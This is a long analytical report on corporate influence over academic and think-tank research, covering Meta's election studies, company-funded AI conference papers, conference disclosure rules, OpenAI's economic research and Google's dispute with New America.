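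### Is collaboration a conflict of interest?

Collaboration was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding and employment. Academics can write a paper with a company's scientists without receiving any money from the company, and many may not think they need to declare it. Counting only payments would give a figure below 49%. But papers that disclosed their ties had a similar mix of collaboration, funding and employment to papers that didn't, so authors were not simply declaring their grants and leaving out their co-authors.

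The count may also be too low. The researchers compared editors' CVs with public sources and found only 14% of the years of company funding in those sources. Consulting fees, shares and unrestricted gifts are even harder to find. Because support is so concentrated, many of the missing payments probably went to people the researchers had already counted, but some papers that appear independent will not be.

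Bak-Coleman and colleagues have not released their data, because readers could identify the people in it. To check how the team classified a particular author, outsiders would have to rebuild the dataset from public records. The team discloses that Jevin West was on the staff of a project with a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though West received none of the money, and that a research centre two of the four team members belong to has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

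Cailin O'Connor (2026), one of the four, writes in a blog post, *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, that academics who work with or receive money from technology companies asked the group to tone down its research. They objected that social media does not harm people as tobacco does, that the group was being polemical, and that researchers at Meta are good people who do good work. None of these objections is about the figures, although O'Connor is hardly a neutral source for them. The objection about good people is also irrelevant, because a conflict of interest does not depend on anyone's character.

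### Which topics attract company ties

Bak-Coleman and colleagues looked for an agenda effect by sorting the papers into five groups by the sources they cite. Company ties were about as common in the groups on mental health, political behaviour and social networks as in the whole corpus. They were more common in papers on how users share misinformation and less common in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare the findings of studies with and without company ties, as the Cochrane team did, so they have not shown a funding effect in social media research.

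One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users to research that blames product design. Much of the misinformation work consists of experiments on why people share false headlines. But the differences are only associations. Companies may have shifted researchers' interests, or supported people whose interests already suited them. Researchers who suspect that platforms are harmful may also refuse company money. And a study of why people share falsehoods could be useful regardless of what a company hoped to gain from it.

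There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation as on platform dynamics. The misinformation papers each received about half as many academic citations, but in total they attracted far more public attention. Across the whole corpus, papers with company ties had about twice the impact of other papers, by measures that include citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. Exclusive data, company publicity or prominent authors could each explain this difference.

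Internal Meta documents, made public in October 2026 through a lawsuit over harm to minors, are better evidence of what the company wanted. O'Connor describes a plan to work with the US National Academies on a review of social media and young people's mental health, and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions". If that failed, Meta would work with another group and "ensure product feature evaluations are excluded". Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* adds that Meta set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health.

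The documents show what Meta intended, but not whether it succeeded or with whom. After a newspaper suggested that Meta had paid Haidt's academic critics, one of them, Odgers (2026), wrote in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her about what she says in public. A researcher's agreement with Meta, as with any funder, is only weak evidence that the company influenced them.

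### Meta's 2020 election studies

Researchers can depend on a company without taking its money. Before the 2020 US election, 17 outside academics joined researchers at Meta to study how Facebook and Instagram affect political attitudes. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose the other 15. Meta paid for the study, but the academics accepted no payment. Tucker told the Bloomberg reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". Bak-Coleman and colleagues would still count all 17 as having a tie to Meta, because they wrote papers with its employees.

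The project's experiments changed how volunteers used the platforms. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, for example, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited about 35,000 users. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 each to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the others $25 each to do so for one week. Staying off the platforms for longer reduced political participation, mainly online, and had almost no effect on polarisation. The researchers caution that the effects might differ over a longer period, or if everyone left at once.

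Allcott and colleagues also say that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any result. The academics registered the plan in September 2020, before the data existed. The plan already contained the strict correction for multiple tests that Bak-Coleman and colleagues have criticised, so the academics committed to it before anyone could know which result it would affect.

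Meta kept the raw data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees so that they can use such data directly, but this group refused, to avoid a financial tie. Instead, they reviewed Meta's code and watched on a shared screen while its staff ran analyses, which made them more dependent on Meta to carry out the research.

### The observer's verdict

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews, and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), he stood by a published judgement that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the partnership was not a model for others.

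Meta mainly influenced what the academics could study. It could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. The academics working on one paper wanted data on who follows whom, and understood that Meta had said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

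The order of publication also suited Meta. The first four papers included the experiments that changed what users saw, which Meta's researchers had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. Meta recommended finishing them first, and the academics agreed. This made practical sense, because the experiments were the easiest to analyse and *Science* was likely to want them. But the first headlines about the project were mostly about how little Facebook had changed people's views.

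Wagner wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", in a sentence quoted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Times Higher Education quotes a harsher line, that "independence by permission is not independent at all". That line is hard to reconcile with Wagner's statement elsewhere that the collaboration produced independent research. Most likely, Wagner trusted the findings but thought Meta had too much power over what the researchers studied.

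Meta described the arrangement differently. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". He also said the papers added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Few serious researchers had claimed that social media was the only cause, so evidence against that claim does little to clear the company. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but delayed it when Stroud and Tucker protested.

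### The temporary changes to Facebook

One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm arranges, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Among other temporary measures during the study, Meta changed this algorithm to promote more reliable news. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out that this altered the feed the researchers were using as a baseline. The usual feed seemed to expose people to less misinformation, but this was probably because of the temporary change, which Meta reversed in March 2021.

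None of the original papers explicitly mentioned the changes, but Meta told *Science* that it had made them clear to the researchers at the time. If so, the academics share responsibility for the omission, because they controlled the text. Preregistration did not prevent it, because a plan for analysing an experiment does not record changes the company makes to its product during the experiment.

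The argument about the project continued in *PNAS* in 2025. An article there had described the studies as giving Meta control over the coding of variables, meaning the rules for sorting posts and users into categories. Two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), responded in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agreed that companies have too much power over data access, but strongly rejected the claim about coding and the suggestion that the research was part of an effort to absolve platforms of responsibility. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* counters that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and its automated systems for applying them produce findings that others can't replicate.

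Both sides may be partly right, because an academic can decide how to analyse posts that Meta has labelled "political" and still depend on Meta's definition of the term. ICPSR's *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023) announced a public archive of the project's data. Other researchers can use the archive to rerun some of the analyses, but not to examine anything that Meta chose not to supply.

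Tucker defended the project by saying it showed how much the public gains when platforms share data. Critics would mostly agree, but want the law to require platforms to do so. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) say they are not criticising the academics, although Freiling also co-wrote the article that González-Bailón and Lazer had attacked. Heiss and Freiling point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data. Early reports suggest that many platforms have read the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons.

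Heiss and Freiling also call for reviews that compare the findings of social media studies with and without company involvement, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not attempt. Such reviews would be hard to do well because some experiments cannot be run without a platform's help, so they would have no independent counterpart.

The academics, who refused payment, used their universities' resources to hire research assistants and a public relations firm. Wagner told Hendrix that scholars in many other countries could not afford to work on those terms, so a rule against company money might leave such projects to people at rich institutions.

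### How readers react to a conflict of interest

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) tested how much disclosure changes readers' trust. They showed academic economists and a representative sample of Americans short descriptions of research, and told them it had passed peer review and appeared in a prestigious journal. They asked how much people trusted the findings, then added a randomly chosen disclosure and asked again. Trust fell by about 30% on average, and by less among economists who publish in the top journals.

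People in the survey worried more about control over data than about money. Their trust dropped by over 20% when a study used private data and its findings suited the company that supplied them, and by about 50% when the company also had a right to review the results. Trust rose by about 12% when the company had explicitly given up that right. These figures suggest that Meta's promise not to block any findings should have reassured readers, but the people surveyed were judging a brief, invented description and knew nothing about withheld network data or temporary changes to an algorithm.

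The experiment measured distrust but cannot show how much of it was deserved. Some reactions look more like loyalty than judgement. Economists who study competition between companies were more forgiving of a conflict of interest in their own field than of one in finance, while financial economists did the reverse. Disclosing the author's political party also reduced trust in a study of access to abortion by 17%, which suggests readers would discount work by the industry's committed opponents as well.

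Readers can only make such adjustments if they know about the conflict, and just 2% of the economists thought that their colleagues disclosed conflicts adequately. Barrios and colleagues argue that poor disclosure harms independent researchers, because readers who cannot tell whose work is compromised will trust everyone's a little less. They want journals to punish authors who don't disclose conflicts, to publish the terms on which authors obtained their data, and to reject papers if the data's owner had more power to approve them than confidentiality requires.

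## Company-funded papers at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, which peer-review papers much as journals do. Companies fund some of this work and employ many of the researchers. Several studies have measured how common these ties are and how much attention company-funded papers receive.

### How many papers companies fund

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a publication database that collects them mainly from papers' acknowledgements. One person checked the roughly 4,200 names that appeared at least ten times, which made up only 5% of all the names but 74% of the times a paper named a funder. That person classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit, so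 "Big Tech" in the title covers companies of every size. Software then compared the remaining names with the resulting list of 216 companies.

Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies have begun to skip conferences and release important work themselves, as OpenAI did with its report on GPT-4, but they cannot confirm this with their data. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The rest acknowledged no funding.

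The true share of company-funded papers is probably higher. Some authors forget to acknowledge a funder, and others may not think of free computing as funding. Papers by a company's own staff count only if they acknowledge the company's money, so some are probably counted as unfunded. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the researchers could not find it in their version of Scopus.

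### How much attention the papers get

Gnewuch and Ruas devised a "citation preference ratio" to test whether AI researchers cite company-funded work disproportionately often. The ratio for a group of papers is its share of all citations divided by its share of all papers. If companies funded 100 of 1,000 papers, and the 1,000 papers received 5,000 citations, the company-funded papers' proportional share would be 500 citations. Their ratio would be 1.2 if they received 600 citations and 0.8 if they received 400.

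The ratio for company-funded papers rose after 2019 and passed 1 in 2021. The ratio for papers with no acknowledged funding fell over the same period, although it stayed above the company figure until 2022. Simple citation counts show a larger gap:

| Who funded the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| A public or nonprofit body | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
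| No funder acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The paper's best-known figures are less reliable. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each. If every paper has five citations, a group of ten papers and a group of a hundred both have an h-index of 5, which is 50% of the first group but 5% of the second. The method therefore favours small groups, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest.

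Funding also explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.133, and the share of variation explained is the square of that, or about 2%. Gnewuch and Ruas mistakenly interpret the correlation as meaning that funding explains 13.3%.

Companies may attract citations because they recruit well-known researchers or release tools that others use and cite, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. Citations don't measure whether readers agreed with a paper, since critics cite it too.

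### What company-funded papers cite

The title also attributes "greater insularity" to company-funded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas measured insularity by taking the share of these papers' citations that went to other company-funded work and subtracting the average share across all three groups. For example, if the share was 15% for company-funded papers and 12% for each of the other two groups, the average would be 13% and the score would be 2 percentage points, which was also the actual score. The other two groups scored higher for citing their own kind, which hardly supports the title. But a small group has less room for a large score, so the comparison doesn't prove that company-funded researchers are more open either.

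Company-funded papers cited slightly more recent work, averaging 4.8 years old, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited. Company-funded papers also drew on a marginally narrower range of subjects, with 77% of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 72% for unfunded papers.

### Is working for a company a conflict of interest?

Counting authors' employers gives a much higher figure than counting acknowledged funding. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They identified industry affiliations by looking for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of the papers. That share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than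 a third in 2024. Company staff alone wrote only 2.7% of the papers.

The share of papers with a company author was highest at the most prestigious conferences, at 35% for EMNLP and 32% for ACL, compared with 18% for workshops. Gnewuch and Ruas, who also covered EMNLP and ACL, found company funding in only about 11% of language papers between 2018 and 2022, so many papers with a company author evidently do not acknowledge company money.

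Bosten and Kleinberg define any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, although they say such a conflict is not necessarily a problem. Their rule is easy to apply and requires no guesses about motives. But a Google employee who compares the company's translation software with a rival's has a much clearer conflict than one who compiles a dictionary of a rare language. It would be more accurate to call every affiliation a tie, and to call it a conflict only when the employer could gain or lose from the findings. Making that distinction takes judgement, and companies have broad interests, so researchers counting thousands of papers have good reason to prefer the simpler rule.

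Affiliations also don't show company funding when a professor has a company grant but no company job. The first page of a paper lists the professor's employer, but readers may have no way to learn about the grant.

### The Grey Hoodie Project

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with the tobacco industry six years before O'Connor did. The name refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. They argue that research funding can benefit technology companies as it benefited tobacco companies, by improving their image, giving them a say in universities' decisions and events, steering researchers' questions, and identifying academics who might help them. They do not claim that the companies intend all this, because in 2020 nobody had internal documents comparable to the tobacco industry's. Meta has since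 had to release internal documents that begin to fill this gap.

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Only 149 had published enough about their funding to classify, and 77 of those, or 52%, had received money directly from a large technology company. The share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the other professors had received such money, to 73%, if they all had.

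Among professors who had written at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 of 33 (58%) had received company funding. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and student fellowships, the share rose to 32 of 33 (97%). A single internship many years earlier was enough to count towards the 97%, which people often quote. The rate of company funding among AI professors in general was also 58% (48 of 83). Companies were funding people who wrote about ethics, but there is no sign in these numbers that companies favoured them over other AI researchers.

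Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries (59%) on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a company tie. Gnewuch and Ruas later cited this figure as the share of such papers in "top AI journals", though both are general science journals.

Some academics who read a draft objected that peer review already protects research from funders' influence. Abdalla and Abdalla reply that medicine also has peer review, which is not considered a solution there. They concede that four elite universities do not represent the whole field, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harms of an algorithm are harder to establish than those of smoking. They also admit to choosing tobacco as a comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, which may get readers' attention but adds no evidence. One of the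 two had been an intern at Google and was funded partly by an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry.

Google has used the same argument against its critics. When the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability published a report on academics funded by Google, Google questioned the report because Oracle, a competitor, funded the group.

### The missing comparison

These three studies measure how many papers and people have company ties, how often others cite the papers, and which subjects the papers draw on. None compares the conclusions of company-funded papers with those of other papers, so the studies don't show whether funding affects what AI research concludes, or how much.

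Bosten and Kleinberg have released a dataset with the papers' full texts. They suggest using it to check whether papers with company authors present their findings differently, or whether scientists' work changes after they join a company. Most conference papers would be of little use for this because they introduce a new method and report that it works, whoever funded them. The comparison would need papers whose results could embarrass a company, such as tests of whether its product discriminates.

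### What conferences require authors to disclose

NeurIPS has the broadest disclosure rule of four leading conferences and publishers. Under its *Funding Transparency Statement*, authors whose papers are accepted must list any outside support for the work over the previous 36 months, including donated hardware and cloud computing. They must also list any other financial relationships, whatever the amount, that people might think influenced the paper. They don't have to list their main employer again if the paper already names it. NeurIPS had a similar rule in 2020.

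At ICML, another large conference, authors disclose conflicts when they submit a paper and summarise them in the published version. One example of a conflict in its 2026 policy, *Peer-review Ethics*, is industry funding for work that evaluates or promotes the funder's own product. OpenAI's payment for a mathematics benchmark, a standard test of AI models, raised a similar issue outside the conferences.

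Readers may learn less at other conferences. ACL, the association behind the main language-processing conferences, requires authors to disclose conflicts of interest to the organisers at submission but doesn't make them public. ICLR encourages authors to add an ethics statement if they think their paper raises ethical questions, and lists conflicts of interest and sponsorship among the possible topics.

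NeurIPS and ICML hide the disclosures from reviewers, because a funder's name could reveal who wrote the paper. This guards against favouritism, but it also prevents reviewers from taking extra care with a paper whose funder has a stake in the result. ICML lets its programme chairs pass on limited details where they matter. All these rules depend on authors reporting their own ties, and researchers who published social media papers in leading journals often failed to do so. Conference rules also don't cover reports that companies publish on their own websites.

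### OpenAI's economic research

Disclosure cannot help with research that a company never publishes. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. A more recent dispute concerns OpenAI's in-house economists, who study how AI affects jobs and the economy.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a December 2025 report in the magazine WIRED that Tom Cunningham, one of these economists, had left that September, frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on job losses and preferred good news, such as a finding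 that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research, and a spokesperson said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. If so, the economists worked under the executive in charge of the company's political interests.

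A New York Times article in spring 2026 made more specific allegations. According to Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, anonymous sources told the reporter, Jasmine Sun, that Lehane had stopped or sidelined work on five subjects: AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and rural areas, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun that OpenAI wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That could justify dropping long-run forecasts, but it is a poor reason not to count how many women use a product. Nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found.

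OpenAI has continued to publish on employment. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) examines 921 occupations and identifies those at risk of automation. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelancers and larger budgets for AI-related projects. Although these publications show that OpenAI does not forbid the subject, they cannot show whether it withheld less welcome results.

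Companies can also benefit from publishing bad news. Saunders notes that Anthropic, a rival developer, voluntarily published research in which some users regretted decisions they had left to its model, and says the company's brand rests partly on such candour. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would suit it. Researchers studying selective publication would therefore have to ask which findings each company wanted, rather than assume that every company prefers optimistic ones.

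In June 2026 OpenAI offered selected outside economists a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to some of its usage data under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The suggested topics include job displacement, unequal access to AI and students' career choices, which overlap with the work that Lehane reportedly sidelined. Environmental impact is not on the list, although OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive.

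The researchers design and analyze their studies independently, but must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly narrow grounds for requesting changes, but OpenAI could cite "context" to object to almost any unwelcome sentence. It is unclear from the published terms whether OpenAI can block a paper, a power that Meta gave up in its 2020 election study.

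## Google, New America and corporate money in think tanks

A professor who annoys a company that funds research usually keeps their job, because the university pays their salary and may have granted them tenure. Think tank researchers rarely have that protection. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with a team of researchers who had praised a fine against Google, a major donor. The dispute left an unusual amount of evidence, including emails from both sides and a recording of a staff meeting.

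### Google's donations and the 2016 emails

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was on New America's first board and later chaired it for eight years. By 2017 he was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Intercept (2017) reported that Google and Schmidt's family foundation had given New America $21 million over the years. The think tank had named a room the Eric Schmidt Ideas Lab.

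The $21 million averages a little over $1 million a year over New America's 18 years, compared with the organisation's revenue of $38 million in 2016. Losing Google would not have closed it, but money was tight. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) cites internal documents that forecast an $11 million fall in net assets in 2017. New America had no endowment, and the share of its revenue that came from business rose from 5% in 2014 to 12% in 2016.

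Barry Lynn ran Open Markets, a New America programme that studied monopolies. In June 2016 the programme organised a conference where Senator Elizabeth Warren was to speak about the dangers of concentrated corporate power. Days beforehand, New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn by email that he was "imperiling funding for others" and that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. She asked for talking points to explain to Google why it hadn't received more notice.

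Lynn replied that he had told colleagues about the conference and invited another New America programme to co-sponsor it. He said it was not normal practice to alert an outside company to an event, and that his co-sponsor had asked Google employees to join a panel anyway. He also said that Warren had first planned to give the speech at New America's own annual conference. Although he was known for confronting Google, he had discouraged this because it might cause discomfort at a high level, and the speech went ahead elsewhere.

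### The statement and the dismissal

On 27 June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Open Markets published a statement of about 150 words congratulating the EU's competition commissioner and urging US regulators to build on the decision by acting against Google and other dominant platforms such as Amazon. The statement disappeared from New America's website and came back a few hours later.

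Schmidt was unhappy with the statement, a Google spokesperson confirmed to WIRED, whose report MacSurfer carried. Schmidt also asked New America to stop listing him as chairman emeritus, according to a board co-chair cited in the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank* (2017). On 29 June Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. A team member recalls in The Intercept's *How I Got Fired From a D.C. Think Tank* (2017) that this happened within 72 hours of the statement.

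Slaughter gave Lynn two months to turn the programme and its eight full-time employees into a separate organisation. She proposed that they agree on an explanation that disparaged neither side. Lynn went to the New York Times instead. The paper published its story on 30 August, and New America dismissed him the same day.

### The conflicting accounts

Common Dreams (2017) quotes Lynn accusing Google of "throwing its money around Washington and Brussels, and then pulling the strings". In Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017), his colleague Sarah Miller said Schmidt had told Slaughter that either Lynn's team or the funding had to go. But Miller was repeating what Slaughter had supposedly told Lynn about a conversation with Schmidt. Lynn himself told Axios only that Slaughter had made clear that Google and Schmidt were unhappy and that there were "big problems".

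Google denied any part in the decision. It said that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding and that its funding for 2017 had not changed. Unchanged funding is compatible with either account, because a donor whose threat had worked would also have kept paying.

In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called the implication that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false" and blamed the removal on Lynn's repeated refusal to follow the organisation's standards of openness and collegiality. Jonathan Soros, the board's co-chair, told staff that neither Google nor Schmidt had tried to interfere, according to the Benton Institute's *New America Chair Says Google Didn’t Prompt Critic’s Ouster*. Slaughter weakened her case on Twitter by first writing that the New York Times story was false and then that its facts were "largely right" but its interpretation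 wrong.

New America (2017) released three of Slaughter's emails to Lynn, saying it wanted to provide full context, but left out his replies, which The Intercept obtained. In one, Lynn wrote that he understood Open Markets had to leave because of Google's reaction to the statement. Slaughter answered that she was "absolutely not" basing the decision on any response from Google, and that his behaviour had troubled her and his colleagues for over a year.

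A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* points out that if the problem was Lynn's conduct, New America could have dismissed him and kept his staff. Slaughter answered that she had wanted to keep the programme together under his leadership, as New America had done when other programmes became independent.

### What the evidence establishes

The emails show that a year before Lynn's dismissal, New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, connected his work with the risk of losing Google's money. Google's spokesperson confirmed that Schmidt disliked the statement. Neither fact proves that Schmidt threatened anyone, or that Slaughter would have kept Lynn if Schmidt had said nothing.

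Slaughter's stated reason is also hard to separate from the money. In her email, she accused Lynn of failing to give notice when one programme's actions affected others. In 2016 she had complained about the effect on other programmes' funding. Lynn may have been a difficult colleague, but partly because he upset donors.

At a staff meeting after the story broke, Slaughter said New America could not follow the journalistic rule of never showing sources a story in advance. She said courtesy requires a "heads-up" when donors have given money and "you know something really bad". New America later decided against an official policy on such warnings. A warning is much weaker than a right to block publication, but it gives the donor time to object.

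Some evidence supports Slaughter. The board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees among them were confident of its intellectual independence and did not think funder pressure caused Lynn's departure. Christine Rosen, a fellow who resigned over the affair and wrote the Washington Examiner's account, said nobody had ever pressed her to moderate her criticism of technology companies. However, Huggett worked for a board that had already backed Slaughter, and some staff told him that raising concerns got them labelled as troublemakers.

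Franklin Foer, another fellow, wrote a book criticising the technology industry. New America told him the panel at his New York launch would have to be "balanced", which was unusual for such events. He says he later heard that the chief fundraiser had worried about Google's reaction. New America disputes this and says it paid for the writing of the book and promoted it heavily. After Lynn's dismissal, Slaughter cited the book as proof of the think tank's independence.

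Nobody in the dispute claims that Lynn changed a finding. He kept his views and took his team elsewhere, so the immediate effect was to narrow the range of opinion inside New America. The public may have heard more criticism of Google, because the story was national news. The dismissal could still have discouraged others. Rosen cites a radio reporter's conversation with a professor who had considered studying the law that protects internet companies from liability for users' posts, but decided against it because Google funded his work.

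### Evidence from other think tanks

Disputes like this rarely become public, so researchers have to ask the people involved. For *No such thing as a free donation?*, a study of think-tank funding and nuclear weapons policy, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed grant managers and current and former think-tank employees. They also examined the funding of the world's leading foreign-policy think tanks and found that every one took money from donors with an interest in preserving current nuclear policy. Responsible Statecraft describes the study in *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks*.

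The interviewees described little outright censorship. One said that a project ended at a major funder's request, and another that a government had bankrupted an institute by suddenly withdrawing its money. But nearly all the analysts said that they and their colleagues censored themselves. A grant manager said recipients know they may not get another grant if they are "very disloyal". Egeland and Pelopidas think donors have most influence over which questions people ask and who gets funded to answer them.

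People with complaints may be more willing to give interviews, so the study can't show how many analysts in the field censor themselves. It also couldn't compare the work of funded and unfunded institutes, because all the institutes had taken such money. The Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, opposes what it calls a militarised foreign policy, so it has its own reasons to welcome the findings.

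Like nuclear policy research, AI policy research probably depends on renewed grants, since many of its projects also rely on short-term money. But the mix of donors may differ. Governments and arms makers are important funders of nuclear policy research, whereas AI think tanks can also turn to wealthy foundations, some with ties to Anthropic and some that want strict regulation. An analyst who fears losing a company's grant may therefore be able to find other funding, but may be just as reluctant to criticise a foundation that provides it.

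A change of position after a payment would be stronger evidence of influence. Kayser-Bril's *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics* gives an old example. Miller McClintock, the leading American expert on traffic in the early 1920s, wanted to limit the use of cars. In 1925 the carmaker Studebaker offered to finance a research bureau with McClintock as director, and he began to argue for more and larger roads. Studebaker probably never interfered with his research, and he may have changed his mind honestly. But his position did change, unlike that of Lynn or of a grantee chosen for convenient views.

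### Google Academics Inc.

Two months before Slaughter dismissed Lynn's team, critics of Google had made a broader accusation. *Google Academics Inc*, a July 2017 report by the Tech Transparency Project (then called the Google Transparency Project), listed 330 papers that had some connection to Google's money and covered policy questions that mattered to the company. Academics, think tanks, law firms and consultants wrote the papers between 2005 and 2017, and 113 were about antitrust.

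The report says Google directly funded the authors in 54% of cases, or about 178 papers. In the other 152 or so, the authors worked for or were affiliated with an institution Google funded. It also says that 65% of all the papers, about 215, did not disclose Google's funding, and that 26% did not disclose it even though the funding was direct.

The 26% must be a share of all 330 papers, or about 86, because if it were a share of the 178 directly funded papers, the remaining papers with undisclosed funding would outnumber all the indirectly funded ones. On this reading, nearly half of the directly funded papers failed to disclose the money, which is worse than the report's wording suggests. But about 129 of the 215 papers with undisclosed funding, or 60%, came from people who had only failed to mention a donor to an institution, a disclosure many journals don't require.

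The project also stretched the meaning of "Google-funded". It took people who had received Google awards and counted their relevant papers from any later year, so a small grant in 2006 could make an unrelated article in 2016 count as Google-funded. Another search started with papers that thanked Google and looked for other work by the same authors. This is a reasonable way to find examples, but the resulting disclosure rate does not apply to academics in general.

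According to the report, the "overwhelming majority" of the papers tended to support Google's positions. It gives no figure and, unlike the passive-smoking study, did not use assessors who were unaware of the funding to classify the papers. It also lacks a comparison group. Papers on competition peaked in 2012, when US and European authorities were investigating Google, and the report treats this as a sign of strategy. Academics with no Google money probably wrote more about Google and competition that year too.

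The project belonged to the Campaign for Accountability, whose funder Oracle was then suing Google over the software in Android phones. The report criticizes undisclosed sponsorship at length but does not mention Oracle. Oracle's interest is a good reason to check the count, and outsiders can do so because the project published its method and list of papers. They can also confirm the most troubling example, in which Schmidt cited a Google-funded author in written answers to Congress to support his claim that Google was not a monopoly, and did not mention the funding.

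### How much companies give to think tanks

No public source gives the total that technology companies pay to think tanks. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* introduces the most detailed US database, which covers 50 leading think tanks over five years. The database records at least $110 million from foreign governments and $34.7 million from defence contractors. The US government gave at least $1.49 billion, but $1.4 billion of that went to RAND, which does research for the government. Technology companies appear in the database only if they are also defence contractors.

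The Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) counted at least 771 US organisations that Google, Facebook or Amazon had funded since 2015. All three had funded 58 of them, including New America. The list, which relies on the companies' own disclosures and gives no amounts, covers trade associations, chambers of commerce and university programmes as well as think tanks. Being on it is weak evidence of a group's opinions, since one of the 58 is the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for tougher enforcement of competition law.

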